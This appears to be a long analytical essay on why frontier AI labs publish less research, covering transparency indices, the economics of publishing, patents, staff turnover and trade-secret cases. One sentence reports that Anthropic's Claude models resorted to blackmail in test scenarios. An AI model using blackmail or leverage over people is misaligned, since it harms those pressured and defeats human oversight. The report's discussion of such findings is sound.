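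Labs also publish what their models produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Mathematicians can use the results but can't learn from them how OpenAI trained the model.

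Most of what these labs still publish is much less useful to competitors than the transformer paper was. System cards mainly describe how finished models behave, and the mathematics manuscripts mainly present mathematical results. Safety research is a partial exception because some of it also improves models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began largely as a safety technique and became one of the methods that made chatbots useful enough to sell.

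### Safety research that stays inside

That overlap gives labs a reason to keep some safety research private, and there is some evidence that they do. According to El Balad, Google DeepMind blocked two papers. In one, researchers had found Gemini less capable and less safe than GPT-4. The other described security flaws in ChatGPT, and the lab worried that OpenAI would see it as hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed the second case, saying that the lab does not block security research but first gives the affected company time to fix the flaw, as is normal in computer security. If the account is correct, that practice does not explain the first case, which involved no flaw in another company's product.

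Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to be worth the trouble. These reasons, rather than secrecy, may well account for most of the unpublished work.

Labs also have self-interested reasons to keep safety research private. A study that shows a model misbehaving can hurt the company that publishes it. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, much of the press coverage was about Claude. A lab that ran the same test and said nothing would have avoided that coverage. The more a safety method also improves a product, the more a company gives away by publishing it. If labs do hold back important safety work, other labs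 may repeat the same experiments or release models without the protection. The evidence shows that some safety work stays private, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

The labs give governments, evaluators or one another some of the information they withhold from the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure. In 2023, OpenAI promised to share further details of GPT-4 with selected third parties.

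### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of transparency across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that many products can use, such as GPT-4. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scores each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator it satisfies. Some indicators cover how a model is made, such as the data, the compute and the pay of the people who label examples. Others cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and the rest cover how people use it and its effects.

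| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | the researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | reports from 7 companies, the researchers' search for the other 6 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the researchers now asked companies to send in reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as a company's statement that it had used no human labour to create its data. Others, such as the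 amount of training compute, were more substantial.

At least part of the fall in 2025 also comes from the method. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They scored four companies for the first time, and all four were in the bottom half. They also had to compile the information themselves for six companies, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the six as Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

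Newcomers can't explain all of the fall, because the six companies that were in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points, close to the fall in the overall average. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, so Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. Stricter indicators could easily explain the small losses at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, but some of its loss may come from not submitting a report in 2025, as it had in 2024. Meta did submit one and still fell from 60 to 31, so it is the clearest case of a large company becoming more secretive. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in the first edition but last and second to last in 2025.

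Wan and colleagues also found companies that had stopped disclosing information they disclosed in 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that ranked near the top in 2025, had earlier disclosed its model's training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) and energy use. A year later it disclosed neither for its newer model.

The ranking is a poor guide to how much a competitor could learn. Only about a quarter of the 100 indicators cover information that would help a rival build a model, such as data processing, compute use, training stages and code release. The others, which include water use, whistleblower protection and the policy on banned uses, matter to the public, but a company could publish all of them without revealing anything technical. Each indicator is also either satisfied or not, so a company gets the same point for disclosing an ordinary method as for disclosing a breakthrough. Wan and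 colleagues have no indicator for failed experiments or for research that has yet to reach a flagship model. DeepSeek was in the middle group, which averaged 36, even though it had published R1's reinforcement learning method in detail, including the settings.

In the Index, Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute, which matter most to rivals, are among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with how people use their models and what effects the models have. IBM, which scored 95, is the only company that described its training data well enough for others to reproduce it. Neither IBM nor the runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs, is a frontier lab, and all three sell mainly to businesses. Five of the largest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle, and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place with 14 points. The researchers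 suspect that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to earn a high one.

Open weights also don't guarantee much openness about anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release the weights of their models, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much more widely used, averaged 30.

Stanford HAI also publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the whole field. The 2026 edition found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to A News, a Turkish outlet that relayed an Axios article. Secure Privacy, a vendor that summarised the report on its blog, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training data composition, number of weights and training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The AI Index also reports that average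 transparency fell from 58 to 40, but that figure comes from the Transparency Index, so the two reports are not separate evidence of a decline.

### How many papers AI start-ups publish

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint by Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis of Stanford, counts scientific papers from 317 private AI companies that reached a valuation of more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis, a well-known critic of unreliable medical research, was early to point out that the blood-testing company Theranos had published nothing to support its claims. The count includes journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which someone from the company was the first or last author, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who led it.

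Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies, or 52%, had published none. The group as a whole had 2,077 qualifying publications, of which 688 were preprints. In 2025 it led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, about one in a thousand. The 16 most productive companies produced 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of the citations, with OpenAI alone receiving 39%. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had led or co-written five or more of the qualifying papers. The number of papers had almost no correlation with a company's valuation (0.017), so investors don't seem to reward publication.

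The study measures only part of openness, and it probably makes the companies look more secretive than they are. In Celina Zhao's news story for *Science*, reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, points out that many AI companies now announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track. He argues that what matters is whether they release enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on. By that standard, a company that releases its weights with a short blog post can be more useful to other developers than one that publishes a paper but withholds its code, data and weights.

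The sample also leaves out some of the companies that matter most here, including Google, which published the transformer, and Meta, which gave away Llama. Both are publicly traded, so they are not unicorns. Many of the 317 companies build products with other firms' models and may never have had any research to publish, so they can add to the 52% without having withdrawn anything. A count of papers over a company's whole life also can't show whether it publishes less now than it did before GPT-4.

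Among similar companies in the sample, the Chinese ones consistently published more papers than the American ones. Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, has 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, while OpenAI has 30.

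## Why companies published research and why they stopped

A company that publishes a research result lets its rivals use something that it paid to discover. It may still come out ahead. Researchers who want credit for their work are easier to hire, outsiders may improve the result in ways the company can use, and people who adopt the method may buy the company's other products. The main loss is the profit the company could have made as the only one with the result. A company that cared only about profit would publish when

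recruitment + outside improvements + demand for other products > months of exclusive use given up × profit per month of exclusive use

A company that publishes a result gives up exclusive use of it for the leak time, the months rivals would otherwise have needed to get it by some other route. Suppose the leak time for a training method is ten months. If exclusive use adds $1 million a month to the company's profit, publishing costs $10 million, and easier hiring alone might be worth that much. At $50 million a month, publishing costs $500 million. Outsiders don't know the real figures for any frontier lab, but economists have studied some of these terms in other industries.

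### What researchers will give up in order to publish

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them pursue and publish their own research. Comparing salaries across scientists can't answer this, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in his sample had received before choosing a post. Employers that allowed publishing offered lower pay. The difference remained when he left out universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person.

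Stern gives two reasons why a company might allow publishing. Scientists may like publishing enough to accept less pay in return. Publishing may also be a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community, through which the company hears early about discoveries it can sell. The company then earns more and may share the gain with its scientists as higher pay. Companies that allowed publishing made lower offers, which suggests that the first effect on wages was stronger.

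The discount varies widely between people. In *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, so a company that bans publishing has to offer the most extra pay to the people it most wants to hire.

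OpenAI's early hiring is a rough parallel in machine learning. In February 2016 its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, then a backer, that new recruits were getting a $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus or the equivalent in shares. Two people OpenAI wanted were earning close to $800,000 a year at Google and Facebook, much of it in shares, and one of them was hesitating over the pay cut. OpenAI was then promising to share its research, but it was also offering a mission and a place in a new lab, so publishing alone can't explain the pay gap.

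A lab with enough money can overcome most of this preference for publishing by paying researchers more. Some researchers left Google DeepMind over its publication rules, but the survey suggests that others will give up publishing if the pay is good, and a few will do so without extra pay.

### What it costs when rivals use the research

The best evidence on the downside of publishing comes from Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*. They linked 800,000 papers by American companies to the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. They treated citations in a company's own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and citations in a rival's patents as a sign that the rival was using it. They gave a rival's citations more weight the more closely the two companies competed.

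An earlier version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), sets out the trade in a model of two companies with competing products. Only the first does research. Its value is

*v* = Π(*d*₀, *d*₁) − φ(*r*) *d*₀ − γ*r*

Here *r* is the amount of research and γ is its price, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the two companies' innovation, Π is the first company's profit from its products, and φ(*r*) is the cost of each unit of its own innovation. Research lowers φ, but the rival also learns from it and will usually innovate more, which reduces Π. The first company should therefore add research until the saving from one more unit only just covers the price of that unit plus the profit lost to a better-informed rival. The first company's value falls if the rival gets better at learning from the research, and rises if secrecy makes that learning harder.

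Data from 3,807 listed manufacturing companies fit this explanation. Companies were worth more on the stock market when their own patents used their research and less when rivals' patents did. Arora and colleagues point out that if papers worked mainly as advertising to customers, regulators or recruits, citations in rivals' patents should have raised a company's value by confirming the quality of its science.

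A popular research topic could distort the comparison, because it attracts both papers from one company and patents from its rivals. To deal with this, Arora and colleagues used differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent without making a topic more promising. The estimated harm from rivals' use became about eleven times as large but much less certain. Its plausible range ran from almost nothing to twice the estimate. On that estimate, a citation by a rival took away a little under two-thirds as much value as a citation by the company's own patents added. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

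Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto was one of the most inventive corporate labs of the 1970s, but its discoveries often benefited other companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox still recovered its investment for a time because the centre also produced the laser printer, which was close to its main business.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies produced less research when rivals used it. But they measured research by counting papers, so a company that cut its research would look the same in their data as one that kept researching but stopped publishing, as the leading AI labs have. The study still supports the idea that use by rivals discourages openness.

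### How revenue from models changed the comparison

When Google published the transformer in 2017, it earned its money mainly from advertising. A better translation system was useful to Google, but keeping it exclusive would have added little to profits. OpenAI then had no product to sell. Publishing cost both companies so little that even small benefits were enough to justify it.

OpenAI's need for money changed its position. According to OpenAI (2024), its founders estimated in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would require billions of dollars a year for computing power. The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute with Musk, it announced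 a company that could pay investors a limited profit. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3. In late 2024 it announced $6.6 billion in new funding, which, according to Fortune (2026), would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional for-profit company. Investors on such terms are paying for future profits from the models, and publishing how the models are trained could help a competitor take some of those profits.

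| Term | Google and the transformer, 2017 | A lab that sells access to its best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | large: researchers expected to publish | smaller: the lab can offer cash and shares instead |
| Outside improvements | large: rivals' work was public too | still useful, but the lab can read others' papers without publishing its own |
| Demand for other products | Google's software and rented chips | small if the model is the main product |
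| Profit from exclusive use | small | large |

The entries in the table are judgements, since nobody has measured these terms for AI labs. The profit from exclusive use probably changed most. Demand for other products mattered less once the model itself was the product. This helps explain why Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, kept releasing weights for years after OpenAI had stopped. Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, but it became more restrictive soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This is probably because chatbots answer questions people used to type into a search engine, so Google's published methods could now help a rival compete with its main business.

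Each lab has a reason to let others publish, because it can use their research without publishing its own. Google could adopt OpenAI's pre-training method for BERT because OpenAI had published it, and Google could have done so without publishing anything itself. A lab that stops publishing loses the improvements outsiders would have made to its methods, but it can still use what other labs publish. If every lab stops publishing for this reason, they all lose access to each other's research.

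### Why patents did not solve the problem

In principle, a patent lets a company publish a method and still stop rivals from using it. Google patented the transformer. Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a page listing one inventor's patents, dates the first grant to 22 October 2019. The next patent, Gomez, Jones and colleagues (2020), *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks*, followed on 21 July 2020 and lists the transformer paper's eight authors as its inventors. A third, granted on 17 January 2023 and listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*, covers the decoder-only version that GPT models use.

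These dates are late for such a fast-moving field. Uszkoreit had explained the design on Google's public blog in August 2017, more than two years before the first grant. By October 2019 OpenAI had released GPT and the first versions of GPT-2, and it had been using the decoder-only design for more than four years when Google received the third patent. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek still build on the transformer, and no lawsuit by Google against any of them over these patents is widely known. Google may have decided that a fight with other large patent holders wasn't worth it, or it may value the patents mainly as protection against being sued.

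Patents suit training methods poorly for other reasons too. The inventor must describe the method in public, but each country's patent applies only in that country. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including pure mathematics, and a rival can often change a method enough to avoid the wording of a claim. Infringement is especially hard to detect when a rival uses a method only in training, because the rival runs it on its own machines and sells access to the finished model. Secrecy about how a model was built makes other companies' patents harder still to enforce. OpenAI disclosed only that GPT-4 was "Transformer-style", which would give an outside patent holder little evidence of infringement.

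Patents seem to work better for products. In Arora and colleagues' data, a company's value tended to rise with the number of papers its rivals published and fall with the number of patents those rivals held. That makes sense if anyone can use a published paper but a patent closes off part of the market. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *The risk of research*, adds that patents typically do not protect research. Secrecy may be the only protection that works for a training method, and it lasts only until someone leaks the method or finds it independently.

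### The safety case for withholding

Published research could also be misused, which would harm the public more than the company. OpenAI's founders discussed this risk before they had anything to sell. In November 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that the new lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released technology that might endanger humanity. But when OpenAI launched that December, he told an interviewer that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

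On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to the other OpenAI founders a warning that making AI open could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied that AI might go through a "hard takeoff", becoming vastly more capable in a short time. If it did, and if a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to Fortune (2024), which reported the exchange when OpenAI released it.

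In the same email that gave a safety reason for becoming less open later, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. The quotation in the main text of OpenAI's 2024 post ends just before that remark.

In its Charter, OpenAI described publishing most of its research as a public good, but predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Clark (2018) described the Charter as recently published when he testified to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April 2018, almost five years before the GPT-4 report.

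Whether publishing helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those who want to prevent it depends on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose judging this by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask whether defenders already know of the threat, how many people would work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to apply everywhere.

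Publishing a software flaw is usually the better choice once the maker has had time to act. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

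Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is closer to a flaw in physical locks than to a software flaw that can easily be patched, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fakes has limits. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that after a detector had filtered out the obvious fakes, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many such articles. Checking every phone call would also mean surveillance and false alarms.

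Critics of OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2 argued that attackers would build such a model anyway. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to make this point. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the field could have had the idea themselves. Some governments may be able to do the research, they add, but many other wrongdoers have less access to AI specialists and computing power. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because if every group relies on it, the result comes out regardless. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

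They tentatively conclude that, considering only security, publishing AI research does more harm than good in a significant share of cases. This conclusion is based on reasoning and examples rather than measurements of harm, and it leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness. They also warn that secrecy makes labs harder to hold to account, because outsiders can no longer see what the labs are working on.

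### Is safety a cover for competition?

In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune reported. Musk is a poor witness, since he had agreed to the 2016 plan and has run a competitor, xAI, since 2023, but he is not the only one suspicious of OpenAI's motives. Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, interprets a later change to OpenAI's mission statement as a decision to give up safety for profit, according to Fortune.

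The early documents are good evidence that OpenAI's worry about safety was sincere, or at least not invented to protect sales. Its leaders wrote about withholding dangerous work when they had no product. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models when it held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, though it announced its for-profit arm a month later.

The choice of what to withhold fits the commercial motive better than the safety motive. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone depends on what a lab releases. Weights matter most to people who can't afford a training run, including ordinary fraudsters, so keeping weights private can plausibly reduce fraud. The size of GPT-4 and the design of its training run would be of little use to a fraudster, but they would help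 an organisation that can pay for thousands of chips, which in practice means another AI company or a government.

A lab could still have a safety reason to keep training details from such organisations, as in Sutskever's argument about an unscrupulous group with hardware. But that argument is about who gets to build the most powerful systems, a question that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside. A lab that followed it would also withhold exactly what it would withhold for commercial reasons, from nearly the same people. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both reasons.

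What labs share in confidence is a better test of their motives for secrecy. A lab worried only about misuse could give full details to trusted evaluators who promised to keep them secret. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. That is a commercial concern, though a leak to a careless rival could also be a safety problem. Safety probably explains why OpenAI expected to become less open, and competition explains much of when it did so and how far it went.

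### When a hint is enough

Researchers can also give away a promising direction long before they publish a result. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), said that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it, before the original project has time to reach its full potential. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which he said would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

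Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians in 2025 were using AI to do in a day what might once have taken weeks or months. A mathematician who mentioned an idea at a conference used to keep a head start, because anyone else pursuing it had to do the same slow work. If a listener can finish that work overnight, the mathematician loses the head start and much of the reward for having asked a good question.

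In one respect, a rumour is harder to use in machine learning than in mathematics. A computer can often check a proof with little computing power, but someone who hears about a new training method must still test it in experiments, and the large ones need many chips. However, a frontier lab's most important rivals have those chips, and AI agents can write the code for the experiments. A remark such as "that approach worked better than we expected" could be more useful to them than it would have been in 2017.

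Faster tools also weaken the case for keeping a finished result secret. If AI helps rivals find the same method in three months instead of ten, publishing gives up only three months of exclusive use. Faster rediscovery may make researchers more guarded about unfinished ideas but reduce what they lose by publishing finished ones. Tao's warning concerns unfinished ideas, and it is one mathematician's judgement about incentives. Nobody has yet measured whether researchers are sharing less because of AI.

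## How knowledge leaves with staff, in talk and by theft

A lab that stops publishing a training method still has to keep the people who know it from passing it on. They can accidentally reveal it to a friend at another company, take a job there or, in rare cases, copy confidential files for their own business. A lab can deny most of its staff access to its weights, but it can't withhold a method from the staff who need it for their work.

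### Why an idea is harder to guard than weights

Model weights are too large to memorise and can be kept in one place. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's would fill about 670 gigabytes. In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND expects even a modestly protected lab to keep weights on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any lab could isolate its algorithmic insights so completely. Their definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so locking up the code solves only part of the problem.

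An insight's size, its medium, who has access to it and how observable it is all affect how easily it gets out, while its transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it.

| Characteristic | Less exposed | More exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code | a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | a small research team | engineers across the company |
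| Medium | one confidential document | code, slides, chat messages and memory at once |
| Observability | a training trick that leaves no trace in the product | reasoning models, whose behaviour any user can see |
| Transferability | useful for one kind of model | useful for almost any model |
| Shelf life | out of date within weeks | valuable for years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Attention, for example, is easy to pass on in conversation, yet labs still rely on it nine years later.

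The evidence comes mainly from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing. They judged whether attackers at five levels of capability, from amateurs to the most capable states, could use each method on a long list to obtain a lab's insights. The final list has 44 methods, 38 of them from the study of weights. The six new ones include learning from former employees and drawing secrets out of staff in conversation. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who say too much at conferences and social events. They judged former employees a risk even when the attacker is an amateur.

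These are judgements, not counts of actual leaks. Most of the participants worked in security and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group probably knew more about how secrets leak than about how much any particular AI secret is worth.

Buck gives some first-hand evidence of leaks through talk in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog. He writes that he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. Most of his contacts tell him only what their employers would approve of, but occasionally a researcher volunteers something that looks to him like a leak of important commercial information. This is one well-connected person's account, but rivals have such people too, and he adds that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

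### Non-compete clauses

Employers can try to keep knowledge from rivals with non-compete clauses, which bar staff from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, apart from narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 its law has also declared them void when an employee signed them in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so their researchers can resign and join a rival immediately.

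The employer can still enforce a confidentiality agreement. A departing researcher may use general skill and experience but not the old employer's secrets. The distinction is clear for a stolen file but much less clear for judgement. For example, a researcher who watched an expensive method fail won't propose it at the next lab, and so uses what the old lab learned without telling anyone about it.

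Other places allow longer restrictions. English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff and paid them during that time. Chinese law allows up to two years if the employer pays compensation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban that August. The commission dropped its appeal in 2025, which left the matter to the states.

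A year's wait removes some, but not all, of the value of what someone knows. Algorithms improve quickly, so someone returning from a year's leave brings old tuning tricks, but may also bring an idea that stays useful for many years.

The best test of non-compete clauses comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it passed an antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to track when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Relative to those states, Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers after the repeal. The fall was roughly twice as large for inventors with skills specific to their company and for specialists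 in narrow technical fields.

Frontier AI researchers are narrow specialists, whose moves a non-compete would slow most, but even a 16% fall would leave most moves in place. Patent records show a move only if the inventor files another patent afterwards, and they don't show what the inventor told the new employer. The study therefore suggests that Californian labs would lose somewhat fewer people under Michigan's rule, but it is not evidence that they would keep their secrets.

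### Who has moved, and how often

All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google. Lukasz Kaiser, who had announced the code in 2017, joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its reasoning models. Noam Shazeer left the same year to start a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought him back in a deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology. The press valued the deal at about $2.7 billion.

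The founding of Anthropic was probably the move with the largest effect. Dario Amodei and several other leaders of the GPT-3 project left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to start it. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had already published the design of GPT-3, so the founders mainly brought experience of building such a model. OpenAI lost that experience when they left, whereas a lab keeps its knowledge when an idea leaks.

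The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic was younger and growing fast, which probably improved its figures.

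SignalFire collected this data before Meta's hiring campaign of summer 2025. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A memo by Mark Zuckerberg that June named eleven other recruits, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Nine months later Meta released its Muse Spark model. The hiring was accompanied by plans for more computing power and a new organisation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the model came from what the recruits already knew.

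Labs also recruit the outsiders who study them. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in these fields. Curiosity may matter even more than pay, since outsiders can't see how the models work, but those who join must keep what they learn confidential.

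Turnover can be turned into a rough estimate of how long a secret lasts. SignalFire's figure for OpenAI implies that about 1.7% of staff left each month. Suppose that one leaver in ten takes a particular insight to a rival. The chance *p* that any one person who knows it will do so in a given month is then about 0.17%. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak that month is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

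If 20 people know a secret, the chance of a leak is about 3% a month, and the average wait for one is about two and a half years. If 200 people know it, the chance is 28% a month and the average wait is under four months. The one-in-ten figure is a guess. The formula treats departures as independent, but teams often leave together, and rivals try hardest to recruit the people who know most. It also ignores talk, so secrets probably leak sooner than these figures suggest.

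### Lawsuits over what a recruit knows

Because Californian employers can't use non-competes, they rely on trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI's case against OpenAI was an early test of how well this law can protect a frontier lab.

xAI sued in September 2025, after eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to the departures without showing misconduct by OpenAI, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. xAI filed a new complaint in March, and she dismissed that one on 15 June without allowing another attempt.

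By then, the case had narrowed to one event. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of revealing how it had trained its model Grok 4 during a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. Lin rejected the claim for two reasons. First, xAI had to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but the people watching could have taken the word to refer to the recruitment process itself. Second, Lin ruled that a company doesn't legally "acquire" a secret just by hearing it, but must do something to get it.

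Under this ruling, a company that listens to a candidate volunteer a former employer's secrets takes much less legal risk than the candidate does. The company would still break the law by using the secrets, but, as with patents, the former employer would have trouble proving that they were used in training. The ruling does not establish that Li revealed anything. It is one district judge's decision, and xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July. On the same day, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

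Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July. Its complaint avoids the weakness in xAI's by alleging active conduct, namely that a former engineer kept a company laptop and took confidential files after he had left. The dispute is mainly about hardware for OpenAI's planned devices, not about training models. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Blumberg reported in July that any remedy could take months or years.

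### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, while still employed there, he copied confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and told the jury about more than 2,000 pages. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a custom networking part and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

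Ding also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one start-up in China and founded another, Zhisuan, in 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from that November, which mentioned Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He resigned from Google in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

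A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

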